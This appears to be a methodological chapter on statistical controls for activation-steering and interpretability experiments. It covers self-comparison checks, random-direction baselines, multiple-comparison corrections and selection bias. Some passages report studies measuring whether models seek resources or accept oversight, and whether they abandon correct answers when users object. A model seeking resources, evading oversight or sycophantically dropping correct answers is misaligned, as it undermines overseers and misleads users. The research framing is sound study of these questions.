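The simplest control compares the unedited model with itself. The true difference is zero, so about 5% of the 95% intervals should exclude zero by chance. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, ran this check on questions about whether models seek resources for themselves, accept human oversight and refuse harmful requests. Each of 40 combinations of model and settings answered every question twice. On the self-interest questions, the two sets of answers typically differed by about three percentage points. The interval excluded zero in 2 of the 40 cases for self-interest, one for oversight and none for harmful requests. These results fit a 5% error rate, but 40 comparisons are too few to estimate the rate precisely, since 2 out of 40 is compatible with a true rate from about 1% to 17%.

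The flattery team would need independent random numbers in the two arms for this check.

An analysis can pass this check, which compares two unedited arms, and still be wrong. The earlier analysis, which treated 100 samples on each of 20 prompts as independent, gave false positives 28% of the time when an edit's effect varied between prompts but averaged zero. Two unedited arms have no such variation, so the same analysis would give false positives only about 2% of the time and appear sound.

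The check also misses any difference between the edited and unedited arms that it doesn't reproduce. Kaplan found that readings of one unmodified model varied by up to about three points between server instances. If the edited and unedited arms run on different servers, the two unedited arms in the check should also run on different servers.

### A hook that adds nothing

Researchers usually steer a model with a hook, a piece of code that intercepts the model's activations and changes them. Running the hook at zero strength tests whether the code itself has side effects. *GEMS* (Deng, 2026) used this check on a method for adding several steering vectors at once, and measured perplexity, which is how badly the model predicts existing text. Perplexity was 14.82 both without the hook and with the hook at zero strength. It rose by 2.2% at full strength.

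However, Deng measured perplexity with a version of the hook that edits every token, while the version used to generate text does not edit the prompt. A more direct check would be to generate replies with the zero-strength hook, using the same random numbers as for the unedited replies, and confirm that the two sets match.

The software used to run hooks can itself cause large differences in a model's output. Aamir and Bin Adil (2026), in *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing*, followed up their earlier study of models that drop correct answers when a user objects. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model fell into repetitive loops in 13% of episodes with the software that supports hooks, but in under 1% with the faster software they used for ordinary runs. They therefore used the hook-supporting software for both arms of each comparison, and each arm had 94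 looping episodes.

If the flattery team used a different program in each arm, the loops alone could lower the flattery rate by 13% of 0.30, or about four percentage points. Using the first program in both arms avoids this problem, but the result then applies to a model that loops far more often than the one people would normally use.

### The steering experiment in "Narrative Lookahead"

*Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* combined several controls in one experiment. The researchers wanted to know whether a model's activations carry information about what will happen next in a story. They had OLMo, a 32-billion-parameter model, write 500 stories from the prompt "Write a long story." A judge model picked out the main events and labeled each as a change within a character, between characters (a social event) or in the outside world. An event could have more than one label. The researchers then trained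 a linear classifier, called a probe, to predict from the activations at the end of one event whether the next would be social. The probe's weights gave them a steering direction, which they tested as follows:

1. They used each of 100 random seeds to generate a story in four conditions: no steering, the probe direction added, the probe direction subtracted, and a random direction added. The random direction had the same length as the probe direction and was at right angles to it.
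2. They repeated this at six strengths, from 1 to 32 times the normal spread of the activations along the probe direction.
3. The judge model labeled the events without seeing the condition, strength or seed.
4. Each story's score was the share of its events that were social. Stories with no events scored zero, and the researchers kept every story, including broken ones.
5. They compared stories with the same seed using sign-flip tests. At each strength they applied Holm's correction, which sets a stricter threshold when there are several tests, to the two tests of the probe direction.

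The table shows how many percentage points the average score changed compared with no steering. The first four values for the random direction come from subtracting other published comparisons.

| Strength | Probe direction added | Probe direction subtracted | Random direction added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +2.4 | +1.1 | +1.6 |
| 2 | +1.6 | −2.4 | −1.9 |
| 4 | +5.9 | −5.6 | −2.8 |
| 8 | +3.6 | −13.7 | −3.1 |
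| 16 | +17.1 | −24.4 | −6.6 |
| 32 | +26.1 | −32.7 | −7.8 |

At the two highest strengths, the random direction also lowered the share of social events, and both 95% intervals excluded zero. The difference between steering with the probe direction and no steering would therefore include some change that a random direction can also produce. Measured against the random direction, the probe direction's effects were still large, at +23.7 and −17.8 points at strength 16 and +33.9 and −24.9 points at strength 32, all with adjusted p-values below 0.001.

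A random control can also make an edit look better than it is. At strength 8, adding the probe direction raised the score by only 3.6 points over no steering, which was not significant. The gain over the random direction was 6.7 points, which was significant, but nearly half of it came from the random direction lowering the score. Researchers should report both comparisons.

The probe direction wasn't specific to social events. At strength 16, adding it also lowered the share of events with a change inside a character by 7.0 points and the share with a change in the outside world by 9.8 points. Since an event can have several labels, a rise in one share doesn't force the others down. At strength 32, adding it left 7 of 100 stories with no events. All the stories came from one prompt, so the results apply only to that prompt.

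### The reversed direction

Subtracting the steering vector instead of adding it is an easy control that is exactly the same size as the edit. If adding the vector pushes a model towards some behavior, subtracting it should usually push the model away. If both move the score in the same direction, a likely explanation is that both damage the text.

Half the difference between the two effects is the part that depends on direction, and half their sum is the part they share. For OLMo at strength 16, the effects are +17.1 and −24.4 points, so the directional part is about 20.7 points and the shared part is about −3.6 points.

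The researchers had also run a pilot on Gemma, a 31-billion-parameter model, with 30 stories per condition. At strength 8, adding the probe direction lowered the score by 11.7 points and subtracting it lowered the score by 13.9. The directional part was 1.1 points and the shared part was −12.8. The judge model flagged 22 of the 30 stories as degenerate when the direction was added and 29 when it was subtracted. If the researchers had only subtracted the direction, the significant drop would have seemed to confirm their prediction. The random direction produced no degenerate stories, so a comparison with it might have seemed convincing too.

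Reversal can also fail because the baseline rate is already low. If the unedited model flattered in only 2% of replies, no edit could lower the rate by more than two percentage points. A successful reversal doesn't show that the vector represents flattery, because a vector for warmth or length might also raise flattery when added and lower it when subtracted.

### How many random directions are enough?

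The small p-values in *Narrative Lookahead* show that the probe direction's effect differs from that of one random direction. More seeds would measure that random direction's effect more precisely, but wouldn't show what effects other random directions have. Testing whether the probe direction is unusual requires many random directions, just as a claim about prompts in general requires many prompts.

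Suppose researchers measure an edit and $m$ random directions in the same way. If the edit is no different from a random direction, each of the $m+1$ effects is equally likely to be the largest. Let $b$ be the number of random directions with an effect at least as large as the edit's, ignoring sign. The p-value is

$$p = \frac{b+1}{m+1}.$$

With $m$ random directions, the p-value can't be lower than $1/(m+1)$, even if the edit has a larger effect than all of them. That minimum is 0.50 with one random direction, 0.17 with five, 0.05 with 19 and 0.01 with 99.

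The controls also need enough samples. Suppose the flattery team tests 19 random directions that do nothing, comparing each with fresh unedited replies on 200 prompts. With one sample per prompt, the largest of the 19 measured effects would typically be about 8 points, more than the edit's true effect of 6. With ten samples per prompt, the largest would be about 2.6 points, and the edit's measured effect would probably exceed it. This would take 2,000 replies for each random direction, plus the unedited replies.

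Raj compared steering vectors with three kinds of control, using 20 directions of each kind, at 109 combinations of settings. On average, the steering vectors moved scores in the intended direction by 0.124 (95% interval 0.105 to 0.144), while all three kinds of control averaged close to zero. But in one of these comparisons, the steering vector exceeded the 97.5th percentile of the controls at only 72.5% of the settings. A strong average can therefore include many settings where the edit isn't clearly better than the controls, partly because 20 directions give only a rough estimate of an extreme percentile.

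### Random directions with significant effects

Random directions can have consistent effects. Deng steered a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model with three vectors at once in each of two scenarios. For each of the six vectors, Deng identified 50 tokens that the vector made more likely, then counted how many of 50 prompts showed a rise in those tokens' probability. Deng repeated the test with three sets of random vectors, making 18 conditions in all.

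If the random vectors had no consistent effect, about one of the 18 conditions would be significant by chance. Deng reports four, but recalculating the test from the published counts gives six, three with increases and three with decreases. For one group of tokens, probability rose on 35 prompts with one random set, 38 with another, and only 5 with the third.

A random vector can produce such results because it pushes the model the same way on every prompt, and that push may happen to favor some tokens. A significant test against "no effect" therefore doesn't show that a steering vector has more effect than a random one. Deng's real vectors raised the probability of their tokens on 58% to 88% of prompts. They beat all three random sets for four of the six groups of tokens, but with three random sets, the smallest possible p-value for any one group is 1/4. The overall pattern favors the real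 vectors, but the evidence is much weaker than their individual p-values, some below 0.0001, suggest.

### Is a random direction of equal size a fair control?

Two pushes of equal size can disturb a model by very different amounts. A small push of size $\alpha$ along a direction $v$ of length one changes a score by approximately $\alpha\, g \cdot v$, where $g$ is the gradient, which points in the direction that raises the score fastest. A random direction in $d$ dimensions is nearly at right angles to $g$, so its effect is typically about $1/\sqrt{d}$ of the largest possible, or about 1/45 when $d$ is 2,048. Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026) prove a related result in *Many Perturbations, Shared Failure Dynamics*, showing that internal changes of equal size need not have equal effects on an output.

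A vector built from real activations is more likely than a random one to lie along directions that affect the output, so beating a random vector of equal size is often easy. *Steering the Language Axis* (Srivastav, 2026) steered a small Qwen model from English to Chinese. Steering at one layer made 99.4% of the output characters Chinese, compared with 2.7% for random directions of equal size. But random directions caused some drift between languages in the late layers of a small Llama model. In *Angular Steering* (2025), which rotates activations within a plane, rotation in a random plane had little or no effect in five of six models. The control should therefore use the same model, layer and strength as the edit.

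Researchers can instead use controls that disturb the model as much as the edit does. For one kind of control, Raj matched random directions to the steering vector by how much each changed next-token probabilities on unrelated prompts. Matching succeeded for 94.7% of the attempted controls, and the steering vectors still had much larger effects. This makes general disruption a less likely explanation for those effects.

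Matching controls to the edit by disturbance is difficult because the result depends on the prompts used. A precise edit barely changes replies to unrelated prompts, so a control matched on those prompts may be very weak. Matching on prompts that invite flattery would count the intended change as disturbance. The flattery team could avoid choosing between the two sets of prompts by running both the edit and the random directions at several strengths, then plotting the drop in flattery against the share of broken replies. If the edit lowers flattery more than the random directions do at every share of broken replies, the conclusion doesn't depend on how the team matched them.

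### Controls that resemble the edit

Some controls keep more of the steering vector's structure. Luo and colleagues used random directions drawn only from the eight-dimensional space in which the activations vary most. They also built a control from the same pairs of examples and by the same method as the steering vector, except that they randomly chose whether to reverse the sign of each pair's difference in activations before averaging. This removes the pairs' consistent link to the behavior.

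Luo and colleagues warn that this control can remain aligned with the vector being tested. In the extreme case where all the differences are identical, every average after sign reversal is a multiple of the original vector, so rescaling it to the same length would produce either the original edit or its reverse.

A vector taken from a related case can be a more informative control than a random one. Hu and colleagues studied multiple-choice questions that a model answered correctly in their original wording but incorrectly after rewording. In 37 such failures, they pushed the model's activations back towards those for the original wording, which restored the correct answer 16 times. Random directions matched for size restored it in 0 of 148 attempts, while directions taken from other questions with the same correct answer letter restored it in 10 of 148. Random directions alone would not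 have shown that a direction from a different question sometimes works too.

Kirtane and Huang (2026), in *Language Steering for Multilingual In-Context Learning*, used vectors for other languages in a similar way. They gave a Llama model worked examples in English and mathematics questions in 12 languages, steering it with a vector for the language of each question:

| Steering vector | Average accuracy |
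|---|---|
| None | 61.0% |
| Random, average of three | 62.4% |
| Most distant language | 62.1% |
| Closest language | 63.6% |
| The question's own language | 65.9% |

The correct vector raised accuracy by 4.9 points, but a random vector of the same size raised it by 1.4. The correct vector's gain was only 2.3 points larger than the gain from the vector for the closest language. For the flattery team, the equivalent control would be a vector for a cooler tone or shorter replies. If that vector also lowered flattery by five points, the team would have little evidence that its own vector acts on flattery specifically.

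Even a clear advantage over random directions doesn't establish that an edit has its intended meaning. Gao, Peng and colleagues compared steering vectors with five random directions of equal size on multiple-choice questions. With the original answer coding, the vectors' average advantage was 4.94 standardized units, ranging from 4.84 to 5.06 across the random directions. With the coding reversed, the average advantage was zero. The random controls showed that the vectors were unusual, but reversing the coding was necessary to show how much their effect depended on the answer format.

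### Finding a direction is different from changing behavior

A direction can predict a behavior without causing it. Aamir and Bin Adil looked for a direction that separates episodes in which a model drops a correct answer from those in which it keeps it. They measured the separation with AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen episode in which the model drops the answer scores higher along the direction than one in which it keeps it. An AUROC of 0.5 means no separation. They compared the AUROC with a threshold obtained by shuffling the episode labels within each question, and also required it to be at least 0.70.

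In a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, the direction scored 0.632, above the shuffled-label threshold of 0.580 but below 0.70. The researchers then ablated each direction by removing it from the model's activations at every layer:

| Model | AUROC | Change in the rate of dropped answers, in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 1.5 billion | 0.632 | −2.1 | −5.9 to 2.1 |
| Llama, 8 billion | 0.710 | +1.4 | −2.0 to 4.8 |
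| Qwen, 7 billion | 0.778 | −4.8 | −8.3 to −1.2 |

Aamir and Bin Adil's experiment can't distinguish the effect of ablating the smallest model's direction from the effect in the larger Qwen model, because the smallest model's interval includes the larger model's estimated drop of 4.8 points. The data therefore support a weaker claim than their conclusion that ablating the smallest model's direction does nothing, and that how well a direction separates the episodes predicts whether removing it matters. The Llama result is more informative because its interval rules out a drop of that size, even though its direction passed both thresholds.

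The negative control was the ablation in the smallest model, which doesn't show what removing a random direction from the 7-billion-parameter model would do. Repeating the ablation in the 7-billion-parameter model with many random directions would test whether the 4.8-point drop is specific to the chosen direction.

### An edit with a known effect

To check their method's sensitivity, Aamir and Bin Adil used it to find a direction separating episodes with a user's objection from those without one. The direction scored a perfect 1.000 in all eight models they tested. This shows the method can find an obvious direction, but it might still miss a weak one. The check also doesn't test whether their ablation can change behavior.

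Kaplan deliberately caused a change to test whether the experiment could detect it. Kaplan trained a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model on 6,000 medical questions with subtly harmful answers, and compared it with a copy trained on correct answers to the same questions. The model trained on harmful answers gave acceptable answers to the self-interest questions 12 percentage points less often (95% interval 8 to 17 points), so the experiment could detect a change of that size.

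The copy trained on correct answers is a control for a weight edit, just as a random direction is a control for a steering vector. The unmodified model refused 87% of harmful requests, compared with 79% after training on correct answers and 62% after training on harmful ones. If the harmfully trained model had been compared only with the unmodified model, the whole 25-point drop would have been attributed to harmful content, although harmless training may account for 8 or 9 points of it.

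Kaplan also varied the share of harmful answers in the training data. At a 75% share, the trained model showed no detectable change on the self-interest questions when it reasoned before answering, but its score fell by 30 points with reasoning switched off. A known-effect check therefore has to use the same settings as the main experiment.

The known effect should also be about as large as the one under study. Suppose the flattery team has another edit that reliably lowers flattery by 20 points. If the team applies that edit to a randomly chosen 30% of the samples in one arm, the expected drop across the arm is six points. The team can run its usual analysis on this arm, without giving the judge model any information about which samples were edited. With 200 prompts, the power calculated earlier was 35%, so the analysis would usually miss this known effect.

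## What happens when many prompts, layers and strengths are tested?

Researchers rarely know in advance which layer and strength will make a steering vector work, so they usually try many. Suppose the flattery team adds its vector at each of 12 layers, with six strengths per layer, and compares all 72 combinations with the unedited arm. If the edit does nothing, each test has a 5% chance of a false positive, so the team should expect 72 × 0.05 = 3.6 false positives. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95⁷², or 97.5%.

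The tests aren't independent, because all 72 edited arms are compared with the same unedited arm. If the unedited replies happen to flatter more than usual, every edited arm looks better than it is. With no true effect and independent draws, any two of the 72 differences have a correlation of 0.5, and the chance of at least one false positive falls to about 71%. The expected number of false positives is still 3.6, so when any occur, there are about five on average. A team that sees five significant settings may think they confirm each other, when all five result from the same chance variation in the unedited arm.

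Bennett, Baird and colleagues (2009) gave a well-known demonstration from brain imaging in *Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon*. They put a dead salmon in an fMRI scanner, which tracks brain activity through changes in blood oxygen, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it what the people were feeling. They then tested each small cube of the scan for a difference in signal between the periods with photographs and the periods of rest. Of 8,064 cubes, 16 had a p-value below 0.001, where chance alone would produce about eight. None remained significant after correction for the number of tests.

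### Three corrections on one list of p-values

Suppose the six strengths at one layer give the p-values below. The other columns show the threshold each p-value must meet under three common corrections. Significant results are in bold.

| p-value | Bonferroni | Holm | Benjamini–Hochberg |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.003 | **0.0083** | **0.0083** | **0.0083** |
| 0.009 | 0.0083 | **0.0100** | **0.0167** |
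| 0.026 | 0.0083 | 0.0125 | **0.0250** |
| 0.031 | 0.0083 | 0.0167 | **0.0333** |
| 0.045 | 0.0083 | 0.0250 | 0.0417 |
| 0.600 | 0.0083 | 0.0500 | 0.0500 |

Without correction, five of the six results are significant. Bonferroni's method divides the 0.05 threshold by the number of tests, which leaves one significant. Holm's method leaves two. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/6, the next smallest with 0.05/5, and so on, and stops at the first p-value above its threshold.

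The Bonferroni and Holm methods both control the family-wise error rate, which is the chance of even one false positive among all the tests. This holds however the tests are correlated. Holm's method never finds fewer effects than Bonferroni's, so there is little reason to prefer Bonferroni's except simplicity.

The Benjamini–Hochberg method sets a threshold for each p-value, equal to 0.05 times the p-value's rank (smallest first) divided by the number of tests. The largest p-value that meets its threshold counts as significant, and so does every smaller one. Here 0.031 meets its threshold, so 0.026 also counts, although it narrowly misses its own. The method controls the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of false positives among the significant results. If the team found 40 significant settings this way, at most about two would be false positives on average. The guarantee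 holds for independent tests and for some kinds of positive correlation.

The Benjamini–Hochberg method suits a team mapping which layers respond to steering, because it can usually tolerate a few false positives. If the team will announce or deploy a single setting, it needs to control the family-wise error rate.

That control can greatly reduce power in a large sweep. Bonferroni's threshold for 72 tests is 0.0007, which requires an estimate at least 3.39 standard errors from zero instead of 1.96. With 200 prompts and one sample per prompt, the power to detect the six-point drop at a given setting falls from 35% to about 3%. With ten samples per prompt, it falls from 99% to 83%.

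### The permutation test on the largest statistic

Bonferroni's method is stricter than necessary when the tests are correlated. A permutation test can take the correlation into account. As *Connectivity-based fixel enhancement*, a paper on brain-scan statistics, explains, a set of tests contains a false positive exactly when its largest statistic passes the threshold. The team therefore needs to know only how large the largest statistic gets by chance. It can extend the sign-flip test from an earlier section:

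1. For each of the 72 settings, compute the paired difference on every prompt and divide the average difference by its standard error.
2. For each prompt, toss a coin. On heads, flip the signs of all 72 of that prompt's differences together.
3. Recompute the 72 statistics and record the largest, ignoring its sign.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 9,999 times.
5. For each setting, count the recorded values that are at least as large as its real statistic, add one, and divide by 10,000. The result is the corrected p-value.

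Flipping the 72 differences together preserves the correlation between them. *Evaluation of Second-Level Inference in fMRI Analysis* describes the same procedure for brain scans, with people in place of prompts.

If every edit is compared with the same unedited arm and the draws are independent, the threshold is about 3.22 standard errors, the same as Bonferroni's for 39 tests. Sharing random numbers across arms can lower it further, because replies at neighboring strengths then resemble each other more than they resemble the unedited replies. If every pair of differences had a correlation of 0.8, the threshold would be about 2.87 standard errors, the same as Bonferroni's for 12 tests.

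The joint flip is slightly approximate here because the real pattern of differences isn't perfectly symmetric. A flattering unedited reply lowers all 72 differences by more than a non-flattering one raises them. This should matter little with 200 prompts.

Formulas that try to account for correlation can fail badly when their assumptions are wrong. In *Controlling the familywise error rate in widefield optical neuroimaging of functional connectivity*, researchers repeatedly split normal mice into two groups and compared their brain images, so every significant difference was false. One formula-based method was set to a family-wise error rate of 5% but produced 62%. Permutation tests always kept to the intended rate.

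### What counts as one family

A family of tests is the set over which a correction controls the rate of false findings. Defining the family narrowly can make the correction almost meaningless. A sensible rule is to include every test that could have supported the same claim. If the team would announce that "steering reduces flattery" after a success at any of the 72 settings, the tests at all 72 belong in one family. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs*, by contrast, corrected its tests separately at each strength.

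Each way of measuring the outcome also adds to the number of tests. *Mega-analysis methods in ENIGMA*, which gives advice for large brain-imaging projects, recommends correcting for the different measurements and hypotheses in a study as well as the different places in the brain. If the flattery team also tries three judge models and reports whichever gives the clearest result, its family has 216 tests.

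A separate question, such as whether steering makes answers less accurate, can have its own family of tests. If the team names one layer and strength as its main test before collecting data, that test needs no correction for multiple comparisons, and the other 71 tests become exploratory.

Liu and colleagues, whose study of figures of speech was discussed earlier, put all 408 of their cross-lingual tests into one Benjamini–Hochberg family. With 239 significant results, the p-value cutoff was about 0.029, compared with 0.00012 under Bonferroni's method. Chance alone would produce about 20 uncorrected false positives in 408 tests, so the general finding that steering transfers between languages is secure. Individual results are less certain, because the method allows about 12 of the 239 to be false on average.

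The choice of which tests to group into a family affected individual results. Llama, one of the four models, had 36 significant results out of 102. If its tests had formed their own family, the threshold would have been 0.018 or lower, and some of the 36 might not have been significant. The many strong effects in the other models made it easier for Llama's weaker effects to reach significance. For steering within a single language, the researchers used a separate family of 22 tests for each model and found significant increases in 61 of 88 cases.

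*The Cost of Language* (Paruchuri, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) studies models that answer multiple-choice questions about images. Its edit moves the activations for each word of the question closer to the average of a cluster of similar activations. The method runs the model with and without this edit, then pushes the answer away from the one the edited model gives. This can improve accuracy when a model relies too much on the text and too little on the image.

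On six tasks with 771 questions in total, the method corrected 75 of one Qwen model's errors and turned 50 correct answers into errors. McNemar's test on the pooled answers gives a p-value of 0.025, or about 0.03 in its exact form. No single task showed a significant effect after Bonferroni correction. The pooled result supports a modest claim about the average over these tasks, but doesn't show which tasks benefit. This model was also one of seven. If success on any of them would have supported the claim, a Bonferroni correction for seven tests would raise the p-value to about 0.18.

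### One test of the average or one test per prompt?

The flattery team could also test each prompt separately. With 200 prompts and ten samples per prompt in each arm, the estimated change for each prompt would have a standard error of about 17 percentage points. After Bonferroni's correction for 200 tests, the edit would have to change a prompt's flattery rate by about 76 points for the test to have 80% power. The edit's real effects mostly lie between a drop of 26 points and a rise of 14, so the team would detect almost none of them. A single test of the average effect on the same data has 99% power, because it combines many drops that are too small to detect individually.

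Without a correction for multiple testing, about ten of 200 prompts would show a significant change at the usual 5% level even if the edit did nothing. The team would then be tempted to explain why those ten differed from the rest.

A claim about a single prompt is useful when that prompt matters in its own right, such as a question thousands of customers ask. The team should name that prompt in advance and draw enough samples. Detecting a 16-point drop on one named prompt takes about 87 samples in each arm. Doing the same for all 200 prompts, with a Bonferroni correction, takes about 223 samples per prompt in each arm, or about 89,000 replies in total.

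Researchers can also use a first experiment to find prompts where the edit seems to have an unusual effect, then test only those prompts, using fresh samples. If they expect the edit to work on poems but not on tax questions, they can divide the prompts into those two groups beforehand and test the average effect in each. If they only want to know whether the effect varies between prompts, they can estimate its between-prompt variance without testing each prompt separately.

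### The best setting looks better than it is

The setting with the largest drop in flattery, which the team will want to report after a sweep, is probably ahead partly by luck. If all 72 settings did nothing, the largest observed drop would average about 6.5 points with one sample per prompt, which is more than the true effect in the running example. With ten samples per prompt, it would average about 2 points. If every setting lowered flattery by 6 points, the best of them would appear to lower it by about 12 with one sample per prompt.

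Correcting the p-values doesn't correct this exaggeration. In the journal version of the salmon study, Bennett and colleagues treat it as a separate problem, which other brain researchers had called the non-independence error. The error arises when researchers use the same data to choose a result and to measure its size. One remedy they mention is to choose the result with half the data and test it on the other half.

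Paruchuri and colleagues report their results under three ways of choosing the strength of the edit, which makes the size of the problem visible. The averages below are over their seven models:

| How they chose the strength | Average change in accuracy | Models that improved |
|---|---|---|
| Best for each task, using the same questions | +3.9 points | 6 of 7 |
| Best on the other five tasks | +0.9 points | 5 of 7 |
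| One fixed value for every task and model | 0.0 points | 4 of 7 |

Some of the decline may reflect a real need for different strengths on different tasks. But the first row doesn't show how much is due to that need and how much to luck, and Paruchuri and colleagues rightly call it an upper bound. Their largest gain on a single task, 16.9 points, comes from the same kind of choice. They used greedy decoding, so sampling noise didn't contribute, but luck in which questions the tasks contained can still produce an apparent gain.

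The flattery team should therefore choose the layer and strength on one set of prompts and test the chosen setting on another. There is then only one final test, so it needs no correction, and its estimate isn't inflated. New samples on the old prompts wouldn't be enough, because the chosen setting may work unusually well on those prompts.

Splitting the experiment also reduces the number of replies needed. To detect a 6-point drop at any given setting with 80% power after a Bonferroni correction, the team would need 190 prompts with ten samples per prompt in all 73 conditions, or about 139,000 replies. If it instead compared the settings on 100 prompts with five samples each, then tested the best one on 84 new prompts with ten samples each, it would need about 38,000. A noisy first stage may pick a mediocre setting, but the second stage will still give an unbiased estimate of that setting's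 effect.

Liu and colleagues used separate data to build the steering vectors, choose the layer and run the final tests. They considered only three candidate layers per model and used one fixed strength. Among the layers that produced reasonably coherent text, they picked the one with the highest rate of the intended figure of speech.

### An advantage that vanished under an equal search

Selecting the best result can also favor one method over another. If two methods are equally good, but researchers try ten settings of the new one and only one of the old, the new method's best result will be about 1.5 standard errors higher on average. For a fair comparison, researchers must search both methods' settings equally thoroughly.

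*Min-p, Max Exaggeration* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and Denisov-Blanch, 2025) found this problem in the evidence for min-p, the rule that discards tokens much less likely than the top one. The original paper reported that min-p produced better and more varied text than other sampling rules, and it was among the highest-rated submissions to a major machine learning conference. One set of its experiments tested about twice as many settings for min-p as for top-p, and about ten times as many as for plain sampling. The original paper also reported the higher of two scores for min-p (52.01 rather than 50.14) but the lower of two for top-p (50.07 rather than 50.43).

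Schaeffer and colleagues repeated the comparison on school mathematics problems with nine models of various families and sizes, each before and after fine-tuning. They ran min-p, top-p and top-k with six settings each at 31 temperatures, and plain sampling at the same temperatures. They then compared each rule's best score among equal numbers of randomly drawn settings, from 1 to 100. Min-p was largely indistinguishable from the others. With a different prompt format, it did better on 2 of 12 models. Khanbayov and Kurban later tested six values of each adjustable rule in their own comparison, also to keep the number of settings equal.

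In the original paper's human ratings, the number of significant results also depends on the correction for multiple tests. Schaeffer and colleagues ran 12 tests on these ratings, comparing min-p with two other rules on quality and diversity at three temperatures. Five tests had p-values below 0.05. One was still significant after Bonferroni's correction, and two would be under the Benjamini–Hochberg method.

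But the original paper had claimed that min-p scored higher "consistently" and in all settings, which requires all 12 tests to succeed. This claim needs no correction for multiple tests, because one failed test is enough to leave it unsupported. The largest p-value was 0.378, so the tests did not support the claim. The original paper had pooled all its ratings into a single test, which can support a claim about the average but not about every setting. The pool also included ratings of top-p at a setting that Schaeffer and colleagues considered badly chosen.

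These results show that min-p's reported advantage depended heavily on how researchers had searched and what they had reported. Min-p could still help in some settings. The large search covered only one benchmark, and the human ratings suggest a possible benefit at high temperatures, where every rule produced worse text than at lower temperatures.

### Dead salmons in AI interpretability

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from the fMRI study and argues that interpretability research has a deeper problem than failing to correct for multiple tests. Its first example uses BERT, an older language model, with random weights in place of its trained ones, so the network had learned nothing. The researchers ran 300 sentences from film reviews through it and tested whether its internal activity correlated with whether each review was positive. Many combinations of layer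 and activity pattern had p-values below 0.05.

The researchers deliberately did not correct for multiple testing, and they don't expect these weak correlations to remain significant after correction. But a simple classifier trained on the same random network also predicted the reviews' sentiment better than chance, and multiple testing can't explain that result. Random layers scramble the input but preserve information about it, so a classifier can still detect which words a review contains.

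It is better to compare the trained network with many random ones. One study trained sentiment classifiers on BERT and on 100 copies with random weights, using 1,000 sentences. Every layer of the trained model beat random guessing by a wide margin, but none was significantly better than the random copies. BERT may still have learned something about sentiment, since its advantage over the random copies grew in the later layers. For grammatical categories such as noun and verb, only the middle layers were significantly better than the random copies.

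A third experiment used a small Pythia model to predict the locations of places from their names. The model's token vectors, before any layer had processed them, already explained about 45% of the variation in location. After passing through random layers, they explained about 38%. The trained layers did slightly better than random ones, and the difference was clear by the end of the network. With random guessing as the baseline, information already in the layers' input would have looked like something the layers had added.

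Even a comparison with random networks can't distinguish between explanations that fit the data equally well. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives a minimal example. Two components, A and B, each copy an input of 0 or 1, and the output is 1 if either component is 1. Switching off one component alone changes nothing because the other still carries the input. "A produces the output," "B produces the output" and "both do" all predict the normal behavior perfectly, so neither more data of the same kind nor a stricter p-value threshold would separate them. Preferring the simplest explanation would rule out "both do," which is correct, and leave a tie between the other two.

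A different intervention does separate them. If the input is 0 and researchers force A to 1, the output becomes 1, so B can't be the whole explanation. Forcing B to 1 shows the same about A. In a large network, researchers don't know in advance which interventions will expose such backup routes. The paper's broader claim is that most common interpretability questions lack a unique answer. The evidence is a survey of past failures and small examples like this one, so it's uncertain how often the problem arises in practice.

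Suppose the flattery team finds that steering at layer 8 and steering at layer 15 both reduce flattery on new prompts. Both findings about behavior stand, because an average effect doesn't depend on having only one explanation, but neither shows that the model produces flattery at that layer. If ablating a component leaves the flattery rate unchanged, the component may still contribute to flattery, with another one taking over when it is switched off.

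## What can a few striking examples prove?

Papers about edits often print two replies to the same prompt, one from the unedited model and one from the edited model. In the flattery experiment, the first might call a user's poem a masterpiece and the second might point out its clichés. Such a pair is easier to grasp than a drop of six percentage points, but its value as evidence depends on how the researchers chose it.

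### Convincing pairs from an edit that does nothing

Suppose the edit has no effect on any prompt, and the team draws one independent sample per prompt in each arm. For a prompt with flattery rate $p_i$, the probability that the unedited reply flatters and the edited reply doesn't is $p_i(1-p_i)$. This averages 0.150 over the prompts, so about 30 of the 200 pairs will show flattery before the edit and none after, and about 30 others will show the reverse. The team could make a useless edit look effective by printing three pairs of the first kind.

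If the edit lowers flattery by six points, flattery disappears in about 36 pairs and appears in about 24. A reader who sees three selected pairs can't tell whether the team chose them from 30 or 36.

Drawing more samples gives the team more examples to choose from. Suppose each reply to a prompt has a 30% chance of being flattering, with or without the edit. With ten samples per arm, the team has a 97% chance of finding both a flattering unedited reply and a non-flattering edited one. Trying many layers and edit strengths adds more candidates.

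Rare behaviors cause the same problem. If 2% of replies in each arm threaten the user, the chance of at least one threat in 200 edited samples is 1 − 0.98²⁰⁰, or about 98%. The team could print a threatening edited reply beside a polite unedited one and suggest that the edit made the model hostile.

### When a single example is strong evidence

One example can be strong evidence if the behavior almost never occurs without the edit. If the unedited model does something once in a million replies, the chance of seeing it at least once in 200 samples is at most 200 in a million, or 0.02%. Even an example picked from all 200 samples would then be hard to explain by luck. To judge such an example, a reader needs to know the unedited rate and how many samples the researchers searched.

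A small unedited arm can't establish that a behavior is very rare without the edit. If none of 200 unedited replies contains the behavior, its true rate could still be about 1.5%, and at that rate it would appear at least once in another 200 replies 95% of the time. If it appears once in the edited arm and never in the unedited arm, that result is just as likely as the reverse when the edit has no effect. If it never appears in the unedited arm, it must appear in at least six edited replies for a two-sided p-value below 0.05.

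One example is enough to prove or disprove some claims. If the edited model gives working instructions for a dangerous task once, that proves it can produce them, though not that the edit caused it to. One flattering reply from the edited model disproves a claim that the edit eliminates flattery. Showing that the edit makes flattery less common requires comparing how often the edited and unedited models flatter.

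### A neuron with three apparent meanings

Interpretability researchers met a similar problem when they used examples to work out what parts of a model mean. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) looked for the sentences that most strongly activated individual neurons in BERT. For neuron 221, the top sentences from a set of Quora questions asked about the meanings of songs. Those from Wikipedia began with dates, and those from novels described characters taking out objects such as a business card or a walkie-talkie. Each dataset alone suggested a clear meaning, but the three meanings had nothing in common.

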